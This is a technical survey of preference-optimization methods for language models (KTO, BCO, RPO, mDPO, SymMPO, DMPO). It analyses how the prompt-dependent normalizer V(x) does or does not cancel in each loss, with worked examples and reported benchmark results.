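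One could instead keep V(x) in the formula as an unknown, but a prompt with one rated response gives only one equation for two unknowns. The rewards for prompt x2, (3, 4, 2), are each 2 points above those for x1, so V(x2) is 3.329. C is the worst response to x2, yet its reward equals that of B, the best response to x1, and raters approve of each 88 per cent of the time. The optimal policy nearly doubles the probability of B at x1 but cuts the probability of C at x2 to about a quarter of its original value. With one rating per prompt, the developer cannot tell from the data whether a response is good or the prompt is easy. Exact scores would not help, since both would be 2. The developer has to assume something about V(x), for instance that it is the same for every prompt or similar for similar prompts.

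A second rating of another response to the same prompt changes this. If the ratings are numerical scores, a developer can fit their difference as REBEL does, and Richemond and colleagues note that this squared error turns into the IPO loss when a preference replaces the score difference. Thumbs work too, provided that they disagree. If two responses are rated independently and exactly one gets a thumbs-up, the probability that it is y1 is

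σ(r1) σ(−r2) / [ σ(r1) σ(−r2) + σ(−r1) σ(r2) ] = σ( r1 − r2 )

because σ(r)/σ(−r) = exp(r). For B and A this is 0.731, exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. A prompt with one approved and one rejected response can therefore go straight into the DPO loss. The hard case is the ordinary user log, in which each prompt has a single rated response.

### KTO and its reference point

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman–Tversky optimization in February 2024 for data of this kind. In the notation used here, the loss for one rated response is

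λ_D [ 1 − σ( ℓ(y) − β z0 ) ] after a thumbs-up

λ_U [ 1 − σ( β z0 − ℓ(y) ) ] after a thumbs-down

The weights λ_D and λ_U are 1 by default. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the reference point z0 (distinct from the reference policy) as the divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref). A thumbs-up pushes the response's log ratio up and a thumbs-down pushes it down. The push is strongest when the log ratio equals βz0 and weakens on either side. The trainer treats z0 as a constant when computing gradients, so z0 affects the size of the push but not its direction.

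Computing z0 exactly would mean sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead uses the other examples in the same small batch. It pairs each prompt with the next example's response, so that prompt 1 goes with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, and the last prompt with response 1. It then averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

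ẑ0 = max( 0, (1/m) Σ_i log( π(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i) ) )

All m examples in the batch share this estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because a prompt's own response was often chosen to be good or bad and has an unusually large log ratio. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. A response that someone else wrote to another prompt is a poor substitute for one the policy would write to this prompt. They also report that after fine-tuning on the same approved responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and one can then set it to zero to save computation.

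### Prospect theory and the charge of a constant normalizer

The reference point comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In experiments with monetary gambles, people valued an outcome z by its distance from a reference point z0, roughly as (z − z0)^0.88 for gains and −2.25 (z0 − z)^0.88 for losses. They felt losses more strongly than gains and became less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues keep the reference point and the S-shape but replace the power function with the logistic function, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. They treat the log ratio as the outcome and assume that a person judges an answer against all the answers the model might have given.

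If z0 were the exact divergence for each prompt, this idea would remove V(x). The average of ℓ(y) under the optimal policy is β KL(π* ‖ π_ref), and it contains the same −V(x) as each log ratio, so

ℓ(y) − β KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = r(x,y) − E_{y′∼π*}[ r(x,y′) ]

For A this is −0.329 − 0.205 = −0.534, which is also its reward of 1 minus the optimal policy's average reward of 1.534. But this replaces the raters' fixed standard with a moving one. KTO would score A below that standard for x1, although 73 per cent of raters approve of it. The labels would need to follow the moving standard too, but they don't when users give a thumbs-up by a fixed standard.

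The batch estimate loses even this cancellation, because it subtracts the same number for every prompt. It would match the exact formula σ(ℓ(y) + V(x)) only if V(x) = −βẑ0 for every prompt in the batch. Richemond and colleagues, whose own method, DRO, learns V(x) with a second network, likewise object that KTO assumes a constant partition function. They add that a constant would be harmless if V(x) were the same for all prompts. In the example here, V(x1) and V(x2) differ by 2.

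Ethayarajh and colleagues could reply that they never set out to estimate Z(x). They state the relation between the log ratio and the reward, including V(x), and note that the two are equivalent in the sense of Rafailov and colleagues. That equivalence is enough for comparisons, but their own Theorem 4.2 shows that it is not enough for single ratings. If the reference point is held fixed, adding a function of the prompt to the reward changes the values that people are supposed to experience, although the optimal policy and the Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same. They count this in KTO's favour because comparisons alone cannot show how satisfied anyone is, but it also proves that KTO's loss depends on something that should not affect the policy.

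KTO's loss also doesn't try to reproduce approval rates. If a share p of raters approve of a response and the two weights are equal, its average loss is

p + (1 − 2p) σ( ℓ(y) − β z0 )

This loss falls as the log ratio rises whenever p exceeds one half, and rises otherwise. It therefore favors raising the probability of every response that gets mostly favorable ratings, limited only by the requirement that probabilities sum to one. With z0 = 0, β = 1 and unlimited ratings of responses from the reference policy, KTO's best policy for x1 is (0.517, 0.483, 0). For x2 it is (0.507, 0.324, 0.169), because all three responses get well over half favorable ratings. The two sets of rewards are equivalent and should lead to the same policy.

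The vote has an advantage when judges disagree. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the optimal DPO policy can then give the minority's favourite the greater probability, while a KTO update favours the majority's choice. In the running example this happens at β = 10, where the optimal policy produces A more often than B although 73 per cent of judges prefer B. This is hardly a fault in DPO, since β = 10 is a strong penalty. They also show that KTO learns little from examples whose log ratios are very far from the reference point, which protects it from mislabelled data at the risk of neglecting examples that are correctly labelled but hard.

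### How well KTO worked

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, for one pass over UltraFeedback. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
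| KTO without z0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score on each test by about 4 points, and KTO still beat DPO by 9.5 points on GSM8K. The shape of the loss mattered more. The results give less support to loss aversion. Halving the weight on approved responses makes losses count twice as much as gains, close to Kahneman and Tversky's estimate of 2.25, but it lowered both scores. For most tasks, the recommended settings give approved responses 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of rejected ones, whereas loss aversion would give rejected ones more.

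When GPT-4 judged models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO was competitive with DPO if both followed fine-tuning. Without prior fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on the Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded 90 per cent of the approved responses for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full data.

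These results show that training can work without both responses in a pair. They are weaker evidence about training on thumbs-ups from users, because nearly all the labels began as comparisons. A response counted as "approved" if it had beaten another response to the same prompt. An easy prompt therefore yields no more approvals than a hard one, so the labels lack information about the part of the reward that V(x) tracks. Discarding one response from each pair does not restore that information.

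*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies KTO's loss, including its reference point, to the separate functions of a program as well as to the whole program. It selects at most one passing and one failing candidate per task, which again keeps easy tasks from supplying most of the approvals.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

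Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, took a different route in April 2024. They train an ordinary classifier to tell approved responses from rejected ones, with the log ratio as its score, and connect this to DPO by an inequality. Write a for the log ratio of the preferred response and b for that of the other. The cross-entropy for the two responses is

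−log σ(a) − log σ(−b) = log[ (1 + e^(−a)) (1 + e^b) ] = log[ 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b ]

The DPO loss is log[1 + e^(b−a)]. The two extra terms in the cross-entropy are positive, so the cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on that loss.

The cross-entropy is a more useful upper bound the closer it is to the DPO loss. For B preferred to A, with the optimal log ratios, the DPO loss is 0.313 and the cross-entropy is 0.955. Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a number δ from both log ratios. This doesn't change a − b, so the DPO loss stays the same, but the extra terms become e^(δ−a) + e^(b−δ). Their sum is smallest when δ = (a + b)/2. Here δ is 0.171, and the cross-entropy falls only to 0.948.

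The two losses also generally have different minima. When 73 per cent of judges prefer B to A, DPO's loss is lowest when B's log ratio exceeds A's by 1. If a developer splits those comparisons into approved and rejected responses, the cross-entropy is lowest when B's shifted log ratio is 1 and A's is −1, a difference of 2. Minimizing the upper bound therefore makes the difference larger than DPO would whenever judges are unevenly split.

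The midpoint has another property that matters more here. For two responses to the same prompt, a − δ is half of a − b, so V(x) cancels. With unpaired data there is no second log ratio from which to compute a midpoint, and Jung and colleagues substitute averages over the whole data set:

δ = ½ ( average ℓ over approved responses + average ℓ over rejected responses )

δ is tracked with a moving average during training. Like KTO's reference point, it is the same for every prompt, so it cannot replace V(x) by itself.

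Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) also has a component that varies with the prompt. The inequality assumes that approved and rejected responses answer the same mix of prompts. But a model that writes well and codes badly will get its thumbs-ups on writing prompts and its thumbs-downs on coding prompts. Jung and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss on each rejected response by p⁺(x)/p⁻(x), where p⁺ and p⁻ are the prompt's frequencies among approved and rejected examples. They estimate the ratio by using a small text-embedding model and logistic regression to predict from the prompt alone whether the rating was a thumbs-up.

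The weights compensate for the missing normalizer better than the inequality suggests. They give every prompt as much total weight on rejections as on approvals, so an easy prompt no longer makes its responses look good. In effect, they subtract the prompt's overall log odds of approval from the reward. If the responses come from the reference policy, these log odds are 0.993 for x1 and 2.884 for x2, and the shift that would make the classifier exact is −0.335 for x1 and −0.445 for x2. Without the weights, the two shifts would differ by 2. If the prompts are equally common, the midpoint rule gives about −0.37, which is close to both.

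| Unlimited ratings, β = 1 | Policy for x1 | Policy for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on log ratios alone | (0.492, 0.394, 0.114) | (0.504, 0.315, 0.181) |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | (0.517, 0.483, 0) | (0.507, 0.324, 0.169) |
| BCO with exact weights | (0.351, 0.598, 0.051) | (0.377, 0.566, 0.057) |
| *Optimal policy* | (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) | (0.360, 0.587, 0.053) |

The exact weights are hard to obtain. With one rating per prompt, we can only learn that a prompt is easy from similar prompts. If two prompts have similar embeddings but differ in difficulty, BCO will again attribute the easy prompt's high rating to the quality of the response.

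The experiments fit this account. On paired data, where the prompts match by construction, Jung and colleagues found that plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO and that adding the shift brought it roughly level. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on the Anthropic data. The researchers then mismatched the prompts by taking most approved responses from one group of tasks and most rejected ones from another. When only a quarter of the training set came from prompts with both kinds of response, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse on the tasks with mostly rejected responses, while weighted BCO still improved it.

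In a more realistic test with absolute labels, Jung and colleagues took the UltraFeedback responses written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. They trained StableLM-2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

| Loss | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.18 |
| With the shift | 13.75 |
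| With the prompt weights | 14.84 |
| With both (BCO) | 16.16 |

The steps are small and come without error margins. With a single classifier instead of an ensemble of eight, the full method reached only 14.60, so the quality of the weights matters. Weighted BCO beat unweighted BCO for both base models and all three sources of responses, while KTO failed to improve StableLM-2 in two of its three cases. Weights based on the classifier's uncertainty about a prompt also beat both KTO and unweighted BCO, even though they do not balance approvals against rejections. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from giving less weight to prompts with one-sided ratings.

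### Pairwise against pointwise losses

BCO's inequality does not settle whether minimizing the upper bound works as well as minimizing the DPO loss when both are possible. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) compares eight losses. Four are pairwise (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and depend on the difference between two scores. The other four are pointwise (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) and treat each response's score separately. Some of the losses use the log ratio to the reference policy as the score, and others use the odds of the response, π/(1 − π), or its probability without a reference policy. Every model had the same fine-tuning and then trained on the same fixed pairs, with a search over learning rates and at least six values of β for each loss.

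| Test | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summaries, win rate | 90.2–91.6 | 87.2–92.6 |
| Llama 8B, Arena-Hard, win rate | 19.0–21.5 | 13.5–17.3 |
| Qwen 7B, mathematics, average score | 28.9–30.2 | 28.4–29.4 |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics, average score | 31.5–32.8 | 30.8–31.0 |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, and the same happened with Mistral 7B. Of the 70 ways to divide eight losses into a top four and a bottom four, only one puts all four pairwise losses on top, which gives the reported p-value of 0.014. The choice of score made no consistent difference. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that keep the score fixed and change only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. ORPO and ASFT share a score, and ASFT's loss is an upper bound on ORPO's by the same inequality that Jung and colleagues use.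 On Arena-Hard, ORPO, which is pairwise, scored 20.9, and ASFT, which is pointwise, scored 13.5. With the score from AlphaPO, the pairwise version led by 31.6 to 29.2 on Qwen 14B.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to V(x), which cancels in pairwise losses but generally not in pointwise ones. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity for raising or lowering all of a prompt's scores together, which does not affect how its responses are ranked. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it has too little for the adjustment to make a difference, so the gap should appear at intermediate difficulty. They report support from a toy experiment with small networks, in which they added a constant to both scores for half of the prompts. The explanation is plausible, but it is easier to tell which tasks are of intermediate difficulty after seeing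 the results than before.

The comparison also weakens some earlier claims. NCA beat DPO by a large margin in its developers' tests on UltraInteract, but after tuning on the mathematics part of the same data, it scored 30.8 on Qwen 14B and DPO scored 32.8. KTO's lead on GSM8K came from runs that used DPO's default learning rate for every method unless otherwise stated, so careful tuning might change that result too. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO or BCO, but they did test APO-Zero, whose loss is KTO's with the reference point at zero and equal weights. It did best of the four pointwise losses on Arena-Hard.

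The experiment used paired data for all eight losses, so it compares forms of the loss and doesn't test how useful single ratings are. The results give a developer who already has comparisons some reason to prefer a pairwise loss. They don't show whether a developer with a million thumbs-ups and a few thousand comparisons should use the ratings or the comparisons.

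## Comparing responses to different prompts, images or histories

A log of individually rated responses may contain an approved response to one prompt and a rejected response to another. Their rewards can be subtracted, but each has its own normalizer. Since 2024, several groups have built training losses on such differences, comparing answers to different questions, the same answer paired with two different images, or two conversations that began alike and then diverged.

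### The leftover term

Write ℓ(x,y) for the log ratio of response y to prompt x. For two prompts x and x′,

r(x,y) − r(x′,y′) = ℓ(x,y) − ℓ(x′,y′) + V(x) − V(x′)

The last two terms cancel if the prompts are the same. A third prompt, x3, has the same reference probabilities as x1 and the equivalent rewards (4, 5, 3). At β = 1 it has the same optimal policy as x1, but V(x3) is 4.329.

| | Reward | Log ratio | V |
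|---|---|---|---|
| Response B to x1 | 2 | 0.671 | 1.329 |
| Response A to x3 | 4 | −0.329 | 4.329 |
| Difference | −2 | 1.000 | −3.000 |

The log ratios put the two responses in the wrong order. Judges comparing them by reward would prefer A at x3 over B at x1 88 per cent of the time, but the log ratios alone predict 27 per cent. A model trained on these preferences without the −3 term would learn to write B less often at x1 and A more often at x3. The optimal policy does the opposite, raising B from 0.3 to 0.587 and lowering A from 0.5 to 0.360.

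Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine the difference between two prompts' log-partition terms, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards leaves those comparisons unchanged. Comparisons across prompts do give information about this difference. The optimal policy doesn't depend on it, but the loss still has to account for it. Otherwise, training will adjust the response probabilities to fit a difference that comes from the prompts.

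### Relative Preference Optimization

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, deliberately compare responses across prompts. They argue that people learn by contrasting similar questions as well as by comparing two answers to the same question. In their example, one prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis and another asks why sunlight matters for plant growth. A poor answer to the second question would also be a poor answer to the first.

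Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) takes the M preferred and N rejected responses in a small batch and arranges every combination in a contrast matrix. The entry for preferred response i and rejected response j is

s_ij = ω_ij [ ℓ(x_i, y_w,i) − ℓ(x_j, y_l,j) ]

and the loss is the average of −log σ(s_ij) over the matrix. With paired data, DPO uses only the diagonal, where i = j. The main version of RPO sets the weights from the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If d_ij is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, then

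ω_ij = exp(−d_ij/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik/τ)

so similar prompts count for more, and each row of weights sums to one. The temperature τ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Two simpler schemes give every entry the same weight, or give 0.8 to the diagonal and share the rest equally.

Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the Anthropic data and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the preferred responses in the test set.

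| Method | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26 |
| RPO, equal weights | 68.36 |
| RPO, 0.8 on the diagonal | 69.92 |
| RPO, embedding weights, unpaired data | 75.00 |
| RPO, embedding weights, paired data | 78.52 |

Contrasting responses across prompts improved the model when the contrasts were weighted by similarity, but made it worse when the prompts were unrelated. On LLaMA2-7B, paired RPO scored 68.75, against 63.67 for DPO and 67.78 for KTO, but unpaired RPO scored only 61.33. Each figure comes from 256 test prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points. The weights also reduce the effective β. If the other seven prompts in a batch of eight are unrelated and τ = 0.5, a prompt's own pair has a weight of about 0.51, which halves β for that pair. DPO's win rate rose from 58.59 to 72.26 as β fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the lowest value Yin and colleagues tried. A DPO run at β = 0.05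 would have helped to separate the effect of the contrasts from the effect of a smaller β.

They include both normalizers in the formula for s_ij and say that the difference between them is meaningful because it reflects how well the reference model answers each prompt. They then drop this difference, arguing that similar prompts should have similar normalizers and that dissimilar prompts get a small weight, which also shrinks the missing term.

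V(x) does measure how good the answers to a prompt can be, but only if rewards are on a common scale across prompts, which comparisons within prompts do not establish. (The appendix also writes Z where log Z belongs. For x1 and x3 this would make the missing term −72 instead of −3.)

The assumption about similar prompts is untested. It could fail, for example, when two arithmetic questions have nearly the same embedding but the reference model usually solves one and fails the other. For dissimilar prompts, the weight multiplies the log-ratio difference as well as the missing term, so the error stays as large relative to the signal. The weights on dissimilar prompts also do not vanish. In the batch of eight described above, the seven unrelated prompts together receive 49 per cent of the row's weight. With unpaired data, a batch may contain no related prompts, and the weights still sum to one.

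Small weights do help, but for a different reason. When ω is small, −log σ(ωΔ) is nearly a straight line in Δ, so shifting Δ by a constant hardly changes the slope. With ω = 0.07, restoring a missing term of −3 when the log ratios are equal would strengthen the update by only about 10 per cent.

V(x) also did not belong in the loss in these experiments. Even the "unpaired" data came from ordinary pairs that Yin and colleagues split and shuffled, as in most of KTO's tests. Such labels contain no information about V(x1) − V(x3), so adding this difference would make the loss depend on something absent from the data. Users give real thumbs-ups by a fixed standard, so a contrast between responses to different prompts does depend on V(x) − V(x′). The experiments therefore do not test the case in which omitting this difference would do the most damage.

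The photosynthesis example rests on the claim that a poor answer about sunlight would also be a poor answer to the photosynthesis question. A loss could express this by using the probability of the poor answer as a response to the photosynthesis question. Both log ratios would then share a prompt, so V would cancel and there would be no need to justify leaving it out. RPO instead computes the poor answer's probability under the prompt it originally answered.

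### One answer under two images

Multimodal language models answer questions about images, so the image m and the question x together serve as the prompt. DPO extends directly to such models as long as both responses concern the same image and question. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that this was not enough to make a model use the image. Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of whether answers describe things that the image does not show, whether it was trained on 10,000 preference pairs with their images or without them. The model seemed to have learned which answers sound better regardless of the image.

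Their method, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes:

−log σ( ℓ(m,x,y_w) − ℓ(m′,x,y_w) )

Here y_w is the preferred answer, m is the original image, and m′ is a random crop of less than 20 per cent of it. A further term, the anchor, is −log σ(ℓ(m,x,y_w) − δ) with δ = 0, which discourages reductions in the preferred answer's probability. The full loss adds these two terms to the ordinary DPO loss.

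On MMHalBench, which scores answers from 0 to 6, Bunny rose from 2.11 to 2.28 with DPO and to 2.96 with mDPO. The share of its answers with hallucinations fell from 58 per cent to 56 per cent with DPO and 42 per cent with mDPO. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 2.19 before training, 2.14 after DPO and 2.39 after mDPO. On another test, AMBER, Bunny's descriptions covered 67.4 per cent of the objects in the image after mDPO, down from 75.6 per cent before training.

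Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that mDPO and several similar methods drop two different normalizers. Since m and m′ are different contexts, the reward difference contains

c = V(m,x) − V(m′,x)

If u is the difference in log ratios, the gradient of the loss with c included is −σ(−(u + c)) ∇u, while that of mDPO's loss is −σ(−u) ∇u. Because c depends on the judges' reward and the reference policy but not on the policy being trained, it has no gradient of its own and changes only the weight on each example's ∇u. At the start of training u is zero, so mDPO gives every example a weight of 0.5. The weight should be 0.047 if c is 3 and 0.953 if c is −3. Liu and colleagues conclude that mDPO makes the model attend too much to some images and too little to others.

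Omitting the partition functions can also make the loss train toward a policy other than the optimal one. Suppose that the original image gives A, B and C the rewards for x3 and the crop gives them the rewards for x1. Every answer's reward is 3 points higher with the original, so the optimal policy gives A the same probability, 0.360, in both cases. The mDPO loss would still keep raising A's probability with the original and lowering it with the crop. In practice, a crop will usually lower the reward of a detailed answer more than that of "I can't tell from this picture". The optimal log ratio of the detailed answer is then higher with the original image, and mDPO changes the log ratios in the right direction.

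One can also defend mDPO without a reward model by treating its loss as a rule that the right image should raise an answer's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the wrong image does. This rule has no missing term, but the policy it produces is not guaranteed to be the optimum of the penalized objective.

### The symmetric replacement and its results

In Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization (SymMPO), Liu and colleagues find a second image m′ that closely resembles m and obtain a good answer y′ to the same question about m′. Each answer then serves as the rejected response for the other image:

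−log σ( ℓ(m,x,y) − ℓ(m,x,y′) ) − log σ( ℓ(m′,x,y′) − ℓ(m′,x,y) )

Each difference compares two answers under the same image, so V(m,x) cancels from the first and V(m′,x) from the second. The model still has to use the image, because the better answer under one image is the worse answer under the other.

The V terms would also cancel in a variant of mDPO that used two answers, y and y′. Comparing y under the two images leaves V(m,x) − V(m′,x), and comparing y′ under them in the opposite order leaves V(m′,x) − V(m,x). Adding the two comparisons before applying the logistic function cancels these terms. mDPO cannot do this because it has only one answer.

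SymMPO contains three other losses: ordinary DPO, a penalty on the squared difference between the two margins in the formula above, and mDPO's anchor applied to both good answers. The margin penalty uses differences within an image, so V cancels. The anchor compares a single log ratio with a fixed number. If the anchor is read as a statement about reward, it omits V(m,x), so the full method is not entirely consistent with the theory in the paper's title. The anchor does make sense as a rule about probabilities.

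Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each method on the same 21,400 image–question pairs. The last two rows each show SymMPO with a different part removed. Lower is better for the two hallucination rates.

| Method | HallusionBench accuracy | Object-HalBench hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.21 | 12.9 | 2.44 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
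| mDPO | 42.78 | 19.9 | 2.71 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
| SymMPO | 44.28 | 19.5 | 2.89 | 42.7 | 82.6 |
| Without the symmetric loss | 43.22 | 18.1 | 2.53 | 50.0 | 81.7 |
| Without the margin penalty | 44.46 | 21.1 | 2.40 | 54.2 | 82.0 |

SymMPO beat mDPO on every measure in the table, and again on the 13-billion-parameter model, but these results are weak evidence that the corrected theory caused the gains. SymMPO learns from an extra answer for every second image, which alone could explain an improvement. On AMBER, mDPO, whose loss has the error, already achieved most of the improvement over DPO. SymMPO without its symmetric loss still beat mDPO on HallusionBench, Object-HalBench and AMBER. On MMHal-Bench, removing the symmetric loss appeared to hurt performance, but removing the margin penalty, which has a weight of only 0.0001, hurt it more. MMHal-Bench has 96 images, so the gap between hallucination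 rates of 50.0 and 42.7 per cent is seven answers.

Liu and colleagues also tried other kinds of second image, and SymMPO did better than mDPO with all of them except plain black ones. They suggest that a black image has no meaningful answer for SymMPO to learn from. This is reasonable, but it means the quality of the second answer can matter more than the correctness of the loss. They don't report the direct test, which would be to put an estimate of c back into mDPO's loss and change nothing else.

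In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rank the right image above three wrong ones with a Plackett–Luce loss. Each image has its own V, so the four values do not cancel, and the loss leaves them out. Even without these normalizers, the method improved LLaVA-1.5-7B by an average of 30.1 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 21.1 per cent for DPO and 0.2 per cent for mDPO. The improvement fell to 22.2 per cent when the three wrong images were chosen at random, so the choice of images evidently matters a lot.

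### Several turns with an environment

An agent that shops on a website or solves a problem by running code acts over several turns. It starts in state s_0, the prompt. At turn t it takes an action a_t, such as a search or a piece of code, and the environment returns a reply. The next state, s_{t+1}, is the whole history up to and including that reply. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Judges or automatic checks compare two trajectories that began with the same prompt.

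Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the normalizer cannot cancel between multi-turn trajectories. They apply the single-turn formula for the optimal policy at each state, which gives a normalizer Z(s) that depends on the state. Two trajectories soon reach different states, so their normalizers differ.

Their remedy, DMPO, changes the penalty. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of turns, with later turns discounted by a factor γ below 1, in which policy π is in state s and takes action a. Shi and colleagues penalize the divergence between d^π and the reference policy's d^ref instead of the divergence between the policies at each state. The formal optimum is

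d*(s,a) = d^ref(s,a) exp( r(s,a)/β ) / Z

with a single Z for all states and actions. Solving for the reward gives the same constant, β log Z, at every turn. A longer trajectory contains this constant more often, so it still doesn't cancel between trajectories of different lengths. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors, so that each trajectory contains the constant exactly once. The environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and drop out of d^π/d^ref. The resulting loss is DPO's, except that the log ratio at turn t of a trajectory with T turns has the weight

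φ(t,T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

With γ = 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.631 and 0.299.

Both steps have drawbacks. Dividing by length changes the model of preference, so that judges are assumed to be indifferent between ten turns worth 1 point each and two such turns. The formal optimum may also be unattainable. For example, if an agent always acts twice, with γ close to 1, β = 1, and rewards of 0 for the first turn and 2 for the second, then under the formula 12 per cent of turns should be first turns and 88 per cent second turns, but every trajectory has one of each. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a state's dependence on earlier states can make the optimum unattainable, and they describe DMPO as a good approximation.

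Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, keep the ordinary penalty and reach a different conclusion. Their derivation follows the one for single tokens, with turns in place of tokens, except that the environment's reply makes the value after an action uncertain. If V(s) is the best penalized value that the agent can still reach from state s, then

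E[ V(s_{t+1}) ] = β log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_t)

where E averages over the environment's possible replies. At the last turn, the reward of the whole trajectory, u, replaces the left-hand side. Adding up all the turns gives

u = Σ_t β log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ) + V(s_0) + Σ_t ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[ V(s_{t+1}) ] )

where the last sum leaves out the final turn. V(s_0) depends only on the shared prompt, so it cancels between two trajectories. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the replies turned out than the agent could expect. If the history determines each reply, as it normally does when the agent runs code, there is no luck and the sum is zero. The DPO loss is then exact if ℓ is the sum of the log ratios of the agent's own actions, without the environment's text.

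To see the difference, suppose an agent makes a query that leads to the situation in either prompt x1 or prompt x3, and then answers. In one version, the agent chooses between two queries, each with a reference probability of one half, and its choice determines which situation follows. In the other, it has only one query, and a fair coin determines the situation.

| | Reaches x1, answers B | Reaches x3, answers A | Difference |
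|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Total log ratio, agent chooses | −1.684 | 0.316 | −2.000 |
| Total log ratio, coin decides | 0.671 | −0.329 | 1.000 |

When the agent chooses, the optimal policy has a 95 per cent chance of picking the query that leads to x3. The log ratios of the two queries then differ by −3, which is exactly the amount missing when we compared x1 with x3 directly. When the coin decides, the query has a log ratio of zero in both cases, so the −3 remains as a difference due to chance. Starting from the same prompt is therefore not enough for the partition function to cancel, because a random reply can create two contexts within one task.

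The two derivations differ in whether they assume that the history determines the environment's replies. Different states alone do not prevent cancellation, contrary to Shi and colleagues' argument, because the states differ in the first version too. The intermediate values cancel because of an action's effect on later turns, which their single-turn formula leaves out. Their task definition describes the environment as a deterministic function from a state and an action to the next state, though their later formulas allow for chance. Discounting doesn't prevent the cancellation either. If it applies to both the penalty and the reward, the exact weights for three turns at γ = 0.9 are 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

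DMPO mostly did slightly better than DPO. With Llama-2-7B and rejected trajectories that included repeated actions and meaningless words, the average reward on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, was 0.666 for DMPO and 0.641 for DPO. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, DMPO did worse on familiar kinds of task (0.433 against 0.474) and slightly better on unfamiliar ones (0.550 against 0.540). The best γ for such noisy data was small, which gives late turns little weight. Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to this low weight, which reduces the harm from noise. That effect would not depend on how the normalizer cancels.

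Xiong and colleagues' method raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH benchmark. These gains include the benefit of collecting new trajectories during training, so they do not measure the value of the derivation alone. Xiong and colleagues also propose a multi-turn version of KTO, in which V(s_0) does not cancel.

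In a conversation with a person, the history does not determine the person's replies, and Xiong and colleagues say their loss is then biased. They suggest training a second network to estimate V(s) and correcting the comparison with its estimate of the luck term.

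## Learning, estimating or computing the normalizer

A network that estimates V could help with ordinary one-turn training too, when each prompt has only one scored response. At the optimum, r(x,y) − V(x) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so each response's log ratio has a definite target. One can therefore train the policy by least squares:

L(π, V) = ½ E[ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )² ]

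The average is over the prompts and responses in the data. The responses have distribution μ(y|x) and may come from people, the reference policy or another model. The loss requires V(x), but not a second response to the same prompt or sampling from the policy during training.

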